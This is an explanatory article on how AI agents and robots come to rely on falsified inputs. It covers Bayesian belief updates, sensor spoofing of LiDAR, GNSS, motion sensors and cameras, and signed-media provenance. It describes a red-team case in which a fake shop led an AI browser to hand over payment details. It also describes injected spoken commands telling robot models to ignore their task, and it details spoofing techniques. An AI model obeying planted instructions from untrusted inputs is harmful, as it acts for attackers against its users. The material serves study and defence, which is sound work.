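# Security and trustworthiness of inputs to AI systems from sensors and environments

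## How an AI system gets from readings to actions

An AI system that acts, whether it steers a car or fills in web forms, gets information about the world only through its inputs, such as camera images, distance measurements, satellite positions, web pages, the output of other programs, and its own stored notes. It cannot fully check most of these inputs before it has to act. Input trustworthiness is the extent to which the system can rely on them anyway. Input security is the narrower question of what happens when somebody deliberately falsifies them. Work on both comes from computer security, the safety engineering of vehicles and machines, and the statistics of evidence, which share only some of their vocabulary. Here an *observation* means whatever reaches the system from outside at a given step, and a *belief* means the system's current estimate of the state of the world.

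At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot rolled onto a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn against a red light. A city bus braked sharply and collided with it, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. Starship Technologies, which makes and operates the robot, blamed the darkness, a lit advertisement behind the traffic lights, and pedestrian and vehicle signals that lined up from where the robot stood. Its operations chief added that the lack of approaching cars may have contributed to the decision to cross, as El Cronista's *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó* reports. These explanations are the operator's own. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*,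 an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists only press reports and no finding by a regulator or court.

The second case involves a software agent, a language model that works in repeated steps through tools such as a browser or a command line. For *Scamlexity*, researchers at the security company Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop from a single prompt. They opened the shop in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, and told it to buy an Apple Watch. According to Engadget's *AI browsers may be the best thing that ever happened to scammers*, Comet completed the purchase and handed over the payment details despite a visibly wrong logo and web address. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* notes that Comet did not do so on every attempt. Guardio sells protection against scams, and its testers, not Comet, picked the shop. So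 the test is good evidence that the failure happens, but not of how often it would happen to a real customer.

The shop existed only to deceive, but no one has reported any tampering with the robot's view of the junction. In both cases, the system first formed a false belief and then acted reasonably on it. Crossing on green is right, and so is buying the watch that the user asked for from Walmart.

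### The loop in symbols

Both machines run the same loop. At step $t$ the system receives an observation $o_t$, revises its belief $b_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The next observation, $o_{t+1}$, depends partly on that action.

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. In words: the belief in a state after an observation is proportional to the belief in it before, multiplied by how probable that observation would be if the state held. For a state $s$,

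$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

In a loop the system also has to allow for its own last action, so it first carries the old belief forward and then corrects it:

$$b_t(s') \propto P(o_t \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum on the right predicts the current state of the world, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the new observation.

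Take a detector that looks for obstacles in a robot's path. One scene in a hundred contains an obstacle. The detector fires on 95% of the scenes with an obstacle and on 2% of the empty ones, and it has just fired:

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.0095}{0.0293} \approx 0.32$$

Although the detector seems excellent, an alarm from it justifies only about a 32% belief that an obstacle is present. Of 10,000 scenes, 100 contain an obstacle, and the detector fires on 95 of them. It also fires on 198 of the 9,900 empty scenes, so only 95 of the 293 alarms are real. A second detection would raise the belief considerably, provided its errors are independent of the first one's. Silence leaves much less doubt than an alarm. The detector stays silent in 9,707 scenes, and only 5 of those, or 0.05%, contain an obstacle. Someone who can suppress a single detection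 can therefore lower the belief from 32% to 0.05%.

This calculation accounts for the detector's reliability only through the 95% and 2% figures, which engineers measure under ordinary conditions. Suppose somebody deliberately sets off the detector in one empty scene out of a hundred. That makes about 390 alarms instead of 293, and the belief after an alarm should be 24%. A system with the right figure could allow for this, but usually nobody has it. Averages are also a poor guide to attacks because the attacker chooses the scene.

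Many systems hold no explicit belief at all. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, writes the behaviour of a language-model agent as

$$a_t \sim P(a_t \mid H_{t-1}, o_{t-1}; \theta)$$

The agent draws its action at random from a distribution that depends on the history so far $H$, the latest observation and the model's trained weights $\theta$. (The observation has the index $t-1$ only because Mostafavi starts counting at a different point in the loop.) The formula has no $b$. The agent's belief that it is in a Walmart shop is implicit in the history and the weights, so there is no stored 32% for an engineer to inspect or a safety rule to act on. Robots with separate modules often handle uncertainty little better. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that perception, planning and control modules rarely pass their uncertainty to one another,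 so a robot may make a forceful movement based on a doubtful reading.

A false observation can also affect later steps. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, trace how this happens. An input alters the agent's reasoning, and the resulting decision changes its memory or calls a tool. The tool changes something outside the agent, which the agent later observes and treats as new information. In the fake shop, any order confirmation would come from the fraudster who runs the shop, but to a naive agent it would look like evidence that the purchase had gone well.

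### What the system takes on trust

A system's *trust surface* is every point where it relies on an observation, prediction or action result that it has not independently checked. For the robot in Tallinn, this probably includes the camera, the software that reads traffic lights, the stored map of the junction, and the assumption that the wheels moved as commanded. For Comet, it includes the web address, the page, any notes from earlier sessions and the payment form's response. Baek and colleagues use a related term, trust boundary, for the interfaces through which hostile information or authority enters or spreads. The trust surface is wider because it also includes faults that involve no attacker, such as a worn wheel encoder.

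Relying on an observation means relying on several properties at once, and an observation can have one without another. An observation is *authentic* if it comes from the source it appears to come from and nobody altered it on the way. It is *accurate* if it correctly describes the world. When a car's wheel spins on ice, the speed signal is authentic because it comes from the right sensor over an intact cable, but the car speed inferred from it is wrong. A forged satellite signal that gives the receiver's true position is accurate but not authentic, and it is dangerous only because the forger can then start to change the position.

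*Freshness* means that the observation still describes the world when it is used. A 300-millisecond-old camera frame can be authentic and accurate about the instant it recorded, but a car travelling at 50 km/h has moved about four metres since then. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of robots and other physical AI systems, lists stale state estimates and communication delay among the defects that can turn an acceptable plan into unsafe movement.

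*Authority* concerns what a source may ask the system to do, which is a separate question from whether its information is true. Suppose a genuine product page gives today's correct price and also contains an instruction for any AI assistant to order two. The page is authentic, accurate and fresh, but it has no authority over the assistant. The user has that authority but can still be wrong about the facts. Someone who says "book the Tuesday train, the meeting is on Wednesday" may have misread the calendar. A system that treats authority and accuracy as the same question will either follow instructions in web pages or assume that its user is always right about the facts.

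### Faults, insufficient functions and attacks

A false belief can arise in three ways, which need different repairs. In a *fault*, a component does not work as specified. In an *insufficient function*, every component works as specified, but the specification did not cover the situation. In an *attack*, someone causes the false belief on purpose.

In March 2026, delivery robots broke the glass of bus shelters in two crashes in Chicago. Each crash is close to a pure example of one of the accidental kinds, though both have mixed causes. The chief executive of Serve Robotics said that three internal sensors failed simultaneously in the first. In the second, Coco Robotics said, dull weather made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and a remote operator then chose to steer around a post and through the shelter. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*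 also reports that the glass was hard to see in the Serve robot's own video, so working sensors might not have prevented that crash.

The Tallinn crash is harder to classify. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports Starship's statement that the light sensor did not work properly, which would be a fault. The same newspaper's Spanish version refers to the robot's sensitivity to light, which sounds more like a camera that met its specification in a scene too difficult for it. The difference matters for the rest of the fleet because a broken sensor affects only one robot, while an insufficient function is present in every robot and causes the same failure whenever the darkness, the advertisement and the angle coincide. Starship says its robots had passed this junction more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Estland* (2026). Even if every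 pass went well, the risk is below roughly 1 in 1,300 per crossing (at 95% confidence) only for crossings like the earlier ones. The record provides very little evidence about the rare combination that may have caused the crash.

Statistics of this kind don't hold under attack, because an attacker looks for the rare combination and then repeats it. Yet an attack can look exactly like an accident from inside the system. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. An attacker's pulse and a chance reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure.

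Regulation and standards for road vehicles nevertheless follow the division closely. ISO 26262 covers faults, meaning hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems malfunction. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers insufficient functions and foreseeable misuse, and excludes cybersecurity and the faults covered by ISO 26262. ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to engineer against attacks. Where UN Regulation 155 applies, a manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system to get a new vehicle type approved. Article 15 of the EU AI Act combines these categories. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be suitably accurate, to withstand errors and faults in themselves and their surroundings, and to resist attacks, including adversarial examples (inputs designed so that a model misreads them). These duties will not apply until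 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to those dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act largely leaves cars to vehicle approval law, where future rules need only take its requirements into account.

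### Untrusted parties inside the loop

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an October 2025 essay in Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan argue that AI agents have changed the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. Analysis of the loop traditionally assumed trusted inputs. A pilot's opponent could jam the radar or hide from it, but had to overcome physical constraints to do so. An agent on the web queries sources that an adversary may control while its loop is running, and anyone can write false text without effort. Schneier and Raghavan argue that an attacker can interfere at every stage, by forging or manipulating inputs when the agent observes, poisoning training data when it orients, corrupting its goals when it decides, and hijacking its tools when it acts. They add that language models have no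 firm boundary between instructions and data.

They conclude that perfect interpretation would not help, since an agent that reads a poisoned page flawlessly still takes in the malicious content. They also conclude that following Boyd's advice to run the loop faster than the opponent harms the agent, because it leaves less time to verify inputs. They describe this as a choice of two from fast, smart and secure.

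The contrast with physical sensing seems overdrawn. Laser pulses and radio signals can also be forged, although the forger needs equipment and has to be within range. A more serious objection is to the essay's premise that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader commented that hospitals and shops consist of fallible people, and that we rely on them fairly well. Engineering results support this objection. In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to build dependable computation from components that err, by duplicating them and taking majorities. If three detectors are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Some systems can even tolerate participants that send false messages. In the classic "Byzantine generals" problem, honest participants who exchange unsigned messages can still agree as long as fewer than a third of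 all participants are traitors.

However, von Neumann's result requires errors that are at least partly independent, and the Byzantine result requires a limit on how many parts the adversary controls. Glare that blinds all three detectors puts the error rate back where it was, and Serve's three simultaneous sensor failures suggest that its sensors shared some cause of failure. A typical browsing agent is even more vulnerable, because one model reads and judges every page and chooses every action, so an attacker only has to fool that model once. The premise is therefore false in general, but it fairly describes agents that have no independent part to outvote the model. Schneier and Raghavan themselves say that integrity is a matter of architecture, so they are closer to their critic than the slogan suggests.

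### What an attacker has, and what counts as success

Claims about attacks are hard to interpret unless they specify the attacker's resources. A *white-box* attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. A *black-box* attacker lacks this access but can send inputs and observe the outputs, or build an attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. White-box results help estimate the worst case, while black-box results help estimate what an outsider could do to a product on sale. The distinction nearly disappears when a model's weights are public. Attacks on physical systems also depend on whether the attacker can get close enough to aim a laser or stick something on a sign, which neither label covers.

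The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which an attack had its intended effect. The rate depends on which effect the tester counts. With the fake shop, a tester could count a success when the agent puts the watch in the basket, when it types in the card number, or when the payment goes through, and the same trials would yield three different rates. For a car, misreading a sign in a single video frame is a much weaker result than failing to stop.

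The number of attempts matters as much. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. A low success rate against a defence may also only mean that the attackers in the test did not adapt to it. Baek and colleagues examined 22 attack studies with public materials and 11 security benchmarks for agents. They found few evaluations in which attackers did adapt, and the metrics varied too much for easy comparison. A success rate of 30% in one study and 60% in another may therefore not show which system is safer.

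## Sensor signals that an attacker can forge

A sensor measures the signal that reaches it, and software uses that measurement to infer what is nearby. A parking sensor, for instance, times an echo, and if the echo returns after six milliseconds, the software infers that something solid is about a metre behind the car. Anyone who can play the right sound at the right moment can make the software detect an obstacle that isn't there, even though the sensor works correctly and its cable is intact. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) similarly explains that a LiDAR sensor accepts a forged signal as legitimate because it arrives on the same physical channel as the real one.

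Feeding a sensor a forged signal is called *spoofing*. *Jamming* is a cruder attack that drowns out the real signal and leaves the sensor without a usable reading. A system can usually detect this loss.

Some spoofers produce the quantity that the sensor measures, such as laser pulses for a LiDAR. Others exploit the sensor's unintended response to a different signal. For example, a motion sensor should respond only to movement, but loud sound of the right pitch also shakes its parts. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys hardware weaknesses of this second kind. The difference matters for defence because padding can keep sound away from a motion sensor without spoiling its measurements, whereas a filter that blocks all laser light at the LiDAR's wavelength also blinds the LiDAR. Encrypting the data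 on the sensor's cable helps in neither case, because the data is already false when it enters the cable.

The price bands below come from *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers. The prices include the device but not the expertise.

| Sensor | What it measures | What can forge it | Price of the device |
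|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Arrival times of radio signals | Imitated or rebroadcast satellite signals | $100 to over $1,000 |
| LiDAR | Return times of laser pulses | Laser pulses | Over $1,000 |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Reflected radio waves | Radio waves | Over $1,000 |
| Ultrasonic distance sensor | Return times of sound pulses | Ultrasound, from within 5 metres | Under $100 |
| Camera | Light on each pixel | Projected light | Under $1,000 |
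| Motion sensor | Movement of tiny parts inside a chip | Sound at their resonant frequency | $100 to $1,000 |
| Microphone | Movement of a membrane | Ultrasound | Over $1,000 |

### LiDAR

A LiDAR computes the distance $d$ from the time $t$ that its laser pulse takes to return:

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the round trip. A car 30 metres ahead returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. If the sensor registers the pulse 100 nanoseconds later than that, it places the car at 45 metres, 15 metres too far away. The LiDAR repeats this measurement at many angles to build up a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional picture that software searches for cars and people.

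An attacker who records a LiDAR pulse and sends it back can only create fake objects at his own distance from the LiDAR or farther, because the pulse takes time to reach him. To make an object appear closer than he is, he must fire before the pulse arrives, which requires knowing where the LiDAR is pointing and when it will fire next. Early models scanned in a fixed pattern, so researchers could synchronise with them. Most newer models, unlike the first generation, randomise the timing of their pulses, according to a comparison table in *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024).

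Until 2023, research of this kind had mostly used a single older LiDAR, the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024) tested nine models from both generations. Random timing defeated the synchronised attacks but not a cruder method called high-frequency removal. In this method, the spoofer floods the LiDAR with strong pulses without trying to match its timing, and these overwrite the true returns with arbitrary distances. This scatters the points that made up a car, so the detector no longer finds it. The attack hid five sedans, though from no more than 10 metres away.

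A second feature, pulse fingerprinting, did protect against attackers, although manufacturers introduced it to keep LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. A LiDAR with fingerprinting marks its own pulses, probably through the interval between two consecutive pulses, and rejects echoes that lack the mark.

The target in those experiments never moved faster than 5 km/h, far slower than normal driving. To test faster cars, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside spoofer that aims itself, which they describe in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. An ordinary camera could find the small LiDAR sensor on the car's roof only from about 5 metres away. An infrared camera could find it from over 100 metres because the LiDAR's own laser shows up as a bright spot. The spoofer could then track a car driving at 60 km/h from 110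 metres away.

High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car reached its braking distance of 20 metres. At 60 km/h, a car covers the 90 metres before that point in a little over five seconds, so the attacker only has to keep the beam on target briefly. A variant of the attack also gets around fingerprinting. A rapid enough stream of pulses will sometimes match the secret interval by chance, but firing that fast overheats the laser. With partial knowledge of the LiDAR's scan timing, the spoofer can stop firing while the sensor is scanning elsewhere, which allowed a pulse rate more than 25 times higher. This version worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. On three commercial LiDARs, it erased over 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

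A stronger fingerprint would be harder to match by chance, but it would need more pulses, and Sato and colleagues point out that doubling the pulses doubles the laser power. That could harm people's eyes. The fingerprint is therefore weak partly for safety reasons, and manufacturers can't just fix it in the next model.

In a last test, the team attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system, and it drove hard into a mock car. This is good evidence that speed and distance don't protect a LiDAR. It is much weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, because the researchers assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height, and a robotaxi also has cameras and radar. According to *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), removing an object from the LiDAR's view leads to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous, the target is close,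 and the LiDAR dominates the vehicle's combined estimate.

Forged pulses can also corrupt a car's estimate of its own position. Many self-driving systems locate themselves by matching the current point cloud against a stored map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a score for how much the match depends on each point, which an attacker can use to choose where along a route to set up. In tests on real ground vehicles, the attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres in each of three popular matching algorithms. Since a typical lane is narrower than that, the car may detect every obstacle correctly and still steer along the wrong lane.

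### Satellite navigation

A GNSS receiver (GNSS covers GPS, Galileo and similar systems) also works from timing. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when it sent its signal. The receiver multiplies the apparent travel time by the speed of light to get an apparent distance $\rho_i$ to satellite $i$:

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,\delta$$

Here $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ is the receiver's position, and $\delta$ is the error of the receiver's cheap clock. The receiver needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error. A timing error of one microsecond in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres.

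Suppose an attacker does no more than pick up all the signals with an antenna at some place $a$ and rebroadcast them. Every signal then reaches the victim with the same extra delay $\tau$, and the equations become

$$\rho_i = \lVert a - s_i \rVert + c\,(\delta + \tau)$$

The four equations have a consistent solution, so checking them against each other won't reveal the forgery. The receiver calculates that it is at $a$ and that its clock is off by slightly more than before. An attacker who generates signals instead of repeating them can make the receiver calculate any position, and can change that position gradually.

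Genuine satellite navigation signals are so weak that a nearby transmitter can easily send a stronger forgery. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) puts their strength in the open at between −130 and −125 dBm, which is less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt. Most civil signals also carry no proof of origin. Galileo now authenticates its navigation messages, but this protects the contents of the message, not the arrival time that the receiver uses to compute distance.

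Unlike LiDAR spoofing, interference with satellite navigation is routine outside the laboratory. The airline trade body IATA reported in June 2025 that losses of GPS signal on airliners had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. By 28 August 2025, Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference that year, compared with 55 in all of 2023. The maritime data company Windward counted roughly 970 affected ships a day in the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025.

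These figures either combine lost signals with false positions or count only lost signals. A lost signal usually results from jamming, while a false position suggests spoofing. Crews may also report more interference as they learn what to look for. Interference in a region doesn't explain every accident there. On 17 June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman, two days after Front Eagle's broadcast position had been on land in Iran. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, citing preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

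Still, the numbers correct a bias in the research. Xu and colleagues leave jamming out of their survey because it gives the attacker less control and is generally easy to detect. Both reasons are sound, but detecting jamming doesn't restore a drone's position fix. An airliner can fall back on inertial navigation and two pilots, which a delivery drone may lack.

### Motion sensors, microphones and cameras

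The motion sensors in drones and phones contain microscopic parts that shift when the device turns or accelerates. Sound at the parts' resonant frequency makes them vibrate, and the chip reports the vibration as movement. A drone can tip over when it corrects for a tilt that never happened.

An attacker can send speech to a microphone using ultrasound, which people nearby can't hear. The attacker varies the ultrasound's strength in the pattern of speech. Because the microphone's membrane and amplifier aren't perfectly linear, that pattern appears in the recording at the frequencies a speech recogniser uses to detect words. A laser beam varied in the same way can also produce a signal when it hits the microphone.

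An attacker can corrupt a camera's image in several ways. A strong laser saturates the image chip. A flickering laser adds coloured stripes, because most cameras read out the image row by row. Electromagnetic interference with the cable between the chip and the processor corrupts some rows, and the processor may then decode the colours wrongly or join parts of two frames. If the camera has an image stabiliser, sound can also blur the picture by making the stabiliser's motion sensor register shaking that did not occur, which the camera then compensates for.

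In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on robots that run *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a spoken or written task directly into movements. They simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, at up to three strengths, against four models on four groups of tasks in a standard simulator. They then used real lasers, projectors, loudspeakers and interference equipment to repeat the attacks on a robot arm with two cameras and a microphone, which had to pick up blocks and put them down. The attackers had no access to the model.

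OpenVLA, the weakest of the four models, failed every simulated task under strong laser blinding and strong ultrasound blur. The model pi0 looked much more robust. The table compares its success on the arm with its success in the simulator at the strongest setting, across the four groups of tasks.

| Attack on pi0 | Tasks completed in simulation | Tasks completed on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 |
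| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 |
| Light projection | 77–98% | 1 of 10 |
| Colour stripes from interference | 81–99% | 6 of 10 |
| Truncated image from interference | 45–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Colour stripes from a laser | 40–96% | 3 of 10 |
| Ultrasound blur | 31–83% | 1 of 10 |
| Spoken instruction drowned out | 5–28% | 0 of 10 |
| False instruction added | 57–92% | 9 of 10 |

For the camera attacks on pi0, it is hard to accept Lu and colleagues' description of the physical results as strongly aligned with the simulated ones. Good performance under attack in the simulator did not guarantee good performance on the arm. Light projection, for example, barely affected the model in the simulator but nearly always defeated it on the arm. Even with only ten trials, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 26% (at 95% confidence), far below the 95% that pi0 reached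 on one group of simulated tasks with truncated images. The related model pi0-fast showed the same gap, completing none of its ten tasks on the arm under any of the six camera attacks. Perhaps the real disturbances were stronger than the simulated ones, or perhaps an hour of training data from the real arm left the models brittle.

In the microphone tests, the false instruction told the robot to ignore its task and not to move. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA with an extra component for following instructions more closely, followed it almost every time and completed none of its ten tasks on the arm. Pi0 mostly carried on with its task. When noise drowned out the spoken task, OpenVLA-OFT still completed seven out of ten, presumably because the scene alone suggested what to do. Resistance to a forged command may therefore come from responding weakly to commands in general, which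 would make it a poor safeguard.

The task success rate is also a poor measure of danger, because a robot that obeys "do not move" counts as a failure just as much as one that drops its load or drives its gripper into the table. Lu and colleagues saw the arm drop its load, hit the table, grasp the wrong objects and move erratically, but the success rates don't distinguish between these failures. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that studies also report how long an attack's effect persists and whether it carries over to other robots.

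As a defence, Lu and colleagues mixed attacked images into the training data. Success without attacks fell by about 3% on average. Under medium ultrasound blur, OpenVLA's success on one group of tasks rose from zero to 67%, but with truncated images it rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%. They tested the retrained models in the simulator, against the same six kinds of attack used in training. The improvement may not hold against real lasers, because the simulator results were a poor guide to how pi0 performed on the arm.

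### Whether such attacks are practical

In a survey, Xu and colleagues mapped 103 paths through a robotic vehicle by which a forged signal could cause a harmful action. Earlier researchers had demonstrated 26 of them, and Xu's team judged most of the other 77 easy to carry out with known techniques. Developers of drone software tend to disagree. When Kim and colleagues reported ten known attacks to the makers of ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, three widely used open-source control programs, some replied that newer hardware and well-tuned filters would deal with them, and others that sensors are the responsibility of hardware designers.

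Kim and colleagues tried to reproduce twelve well-known attacks to find out who is right. At first they could not reproduce six of them, which favoured the developers. In one test they forged GPS signals near a drone, but its estimated position didn't move because the receiver was also using other satellite systems and the motion sensors still gave the correct velocity. The attack worked only after the team fitted an older receiver that used GPS alone and changed the drone's settings to give GPS more weight and the motion sensors less.

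They then built a tool that varies conditions in simulation, such as the vehicle type, software version, flight mode and surroundings, to find out which ones an attack needs. Each attack needed 4.4 kinds of condition on average, many of which the original papers had not mentioned. When these conditions were met, eleven of the twelve attacks succeeded. To see how common the conditions are, the team checked 30,059 flight logs from real users and concluded that the attacks are possible in 57.08% of configurations on average.

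That percentage counts configurations that meet the conditions, and no one attacked those drones. All but 101 of the logs came from PX4, so the figure almost entirely reflects PX4 users who upload their logs. Half of the twelve attacks are "worst-case" versions, which assume abilities that nobody has shown in the real world, such as disturbing all of a drone's motion sensors at once.

Of the six attacks that rely only on abilities researchers have demonstrated, just one could crash ArduPilot in any of the 101 logged configurations. That attack, electromagnetic interference with the internal data lines, could crash 64% of them, but the team lacked the equipment to test it and estimated its effect from a demonstration video. The other five failed mainly because they need old software, a single motion sensor or a rare setup. PX4 did worse. It leaves certain filters in the motion sensors switched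 off, and in the tests a sound attack on one sensor was enough to bring the drone down.

The developers' first reply is partly right. Software and spare sensors stopped most demonstrated attacks from crashing an ArduPilot drone, and an attacker who knows nothing about the target will often fail. But knowing the configuration raised the success rate 2.9 times on average, and an attacker can often learn it by looking up the product. The general claim that sensor attacks are impractical is also wrong for satellite navigation, where pilots and ships' crews meet interference all the time. Whether a false reading would lead to a crash remains doubtful, and depends heavily on the software in between.

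That is also why the second reply, that this is a hardware problem, doesn't hold. When sound disturbed every motion sensor, ArduPilot's own emergency logic made matters worse. It misclassified the false readings as mechanical vibration and switched to a less accurate method of estimating the drone's attitude, and the drone crashed. With that response disabled, the drone flew about 50 seconds longer. Then the software detected a disagreement between the motion sensors and the satellite receiver, and stopped using the receiver, even though the receiver was correct. With this response disabled as well, the software discarded the compass for the same reason. The programmers had ranked the sensors by how often each type fails naturally, and the attack hit the type they trusted most. Kim and colleagues kept the drone fairly stable without changing the hardware by making the software trigger a different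 emergency response, which can hand control to a human pilot. A drone that flies without a pilot would need another fallback.

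## Proof of where an observation came from

A drone accepts a forged GPS signal because the genuine signal contains nothing that shows who sent it. The obvious remedy is to add proof of origin. The *provenance* of an observation is its history: which source produced it, when, and what anyone has done to it since. A photograph's caption can state all of this, but anyone could have written it. Provenance helps against an attacker only if it is hard to forge, and digital signatures are the usual way to make it so.

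### What a signature proves

A signer has two matching keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. Suppose a camera signs a photograph $m$. It first computes a hash $H(m)$, a short number that almost certainly comes out differently if even one bit of the file changes. It then combines the hash with its private key to get the signature:

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(m))$$

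The recipient recomputes the hash from the file and checks it against the signature and the public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced this signature for this hash. Nobody knows a practical way to produce the signature without that key.

A successful test therefore proves only that something with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The calculation is the same for a photograph of a street and a file of random noise. To conclude that a plane stood in front of the camera, the recipient also has to assume that the public key belongs to a real camera, that nobody has copied the private key or made the camera sign something else, that the image chip recorded the light falling on it, and that this light came from a plane. Only the first assumption has any cryptographic support, which comes from a *certificate*, an organisation's signed statement that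 the key belongs to a named owner. The organisation can revoke the certificate if something goes wrong, but that helps only if recipients check whether it has been revoked.

### Signed photographs

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for signed media. A camera or editing program that follows it attaches a signed record of the file's provenance, called a Content Credential. The signature makes later changes to the signed content detectable. C2PA (2025) notes that a credential is not a judgement about whether the provenance data is true. C2PA also acknowledges in its security notes that the standard doesn't stop anyone from removing the whole record. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of forgery, at least while most genuine photographs have none.

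In August 2025, Nikon added a signing function to its Z6 III camera that, according to Nikon, let users prove that a photo came from a Nikon camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes how this failed within weeks. The photographer Adam Horshack found that a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode let the camera sign images it had not taken, and he obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, which also invalidated the credentials on honest users' photographs. But the available checking tools did not check for revocations by default, so they still accepted the pug picture. When Horshack turned on the revocation check, his pictures failed.

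In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard, several checking tools and the coalition's certification programme. They found that tools which follow the standard accept records signed with certificates already known to be compromised, and that different tools can reach inconsistent results. They also found that an attacker can alter the timestamp and that the programme certified products without a technical review. Some of the fixes they proposed have since gone into version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro phone, so the findings are partly out of date.

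### Checking the device

*Device attestation* checks the software on the device that produced the observation. When the device starts, a protected chip hashes the software that is about to run. A verifier later sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the hash. The verifier compares the hash with those of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, a compromised device can't reuse an old answer. If the chip's key is safe, this detects software that someone replaced or modified before it started. Detecting changes made while the software runs requires further measurements.

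*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes such a modification, in which an attacker can use modulated signals to remotely activate malicious code inside a LiDAR. The infected LiDAR may keep publishing plausible measurements, so the attack is hard to notice from outside. The paper recommends protecting the sensor's software first, then attesting it, and using comparison with other sensors as a secondary defence. It adds that trusting a sensor also means trusting its manufacturer, update path and maintainers.

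Attestation probably wouldn't have caught the signed pug image because, as far as anyone has reported, the camera was running Nikon's own unmodified software, which would have been on the approved list. Attestation also wouldn't detect a forged laser pulse, since approved software can process one while working as designed.

### Galileo's delayed keys

Galileo, the European counterpart of GPS, authenticates its navigation data with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Each participating satellite has only 40 bits for OSNMA every two seconds, or 600 bits in a 30-second block, and a single digital signature of a common type would take up 512 of them. OSNMA therefore uses digital signatures sparingly and protects the navigation data with short tags.

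Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, set out the steps. The satellite broadcasts its navigation data. In the next block it broadcasts a tag, computed from that data and a key that is still secret. One block later it publishes the key, and the receiver recomputes the tag. If the two tags match, the data is authentic. Each key is the hash of the one that follows it:

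$$K_i = H(K_{i+1})$$

A receiver can check a new key by hashing it back to a key the receiver already trusts, and ultimately to a root key with an ordinary signature. An attacker can't reverse the hash to find the next key.

Once a key is public, however, anyone can use it to make valid tags for false data. The receiver therefore needs its own clock to check that the data and tag arrived before the key was released. *Improving Galileo OSNMA Time To First Authenticated Fix* (2024) gives the tolerance for error in this clock as 30 seconds. With special slow tags, whose keys are released 300 seconds later than usual, the clock can be up to 330 seconds off. If the error is larger, an attacker can forge any data.

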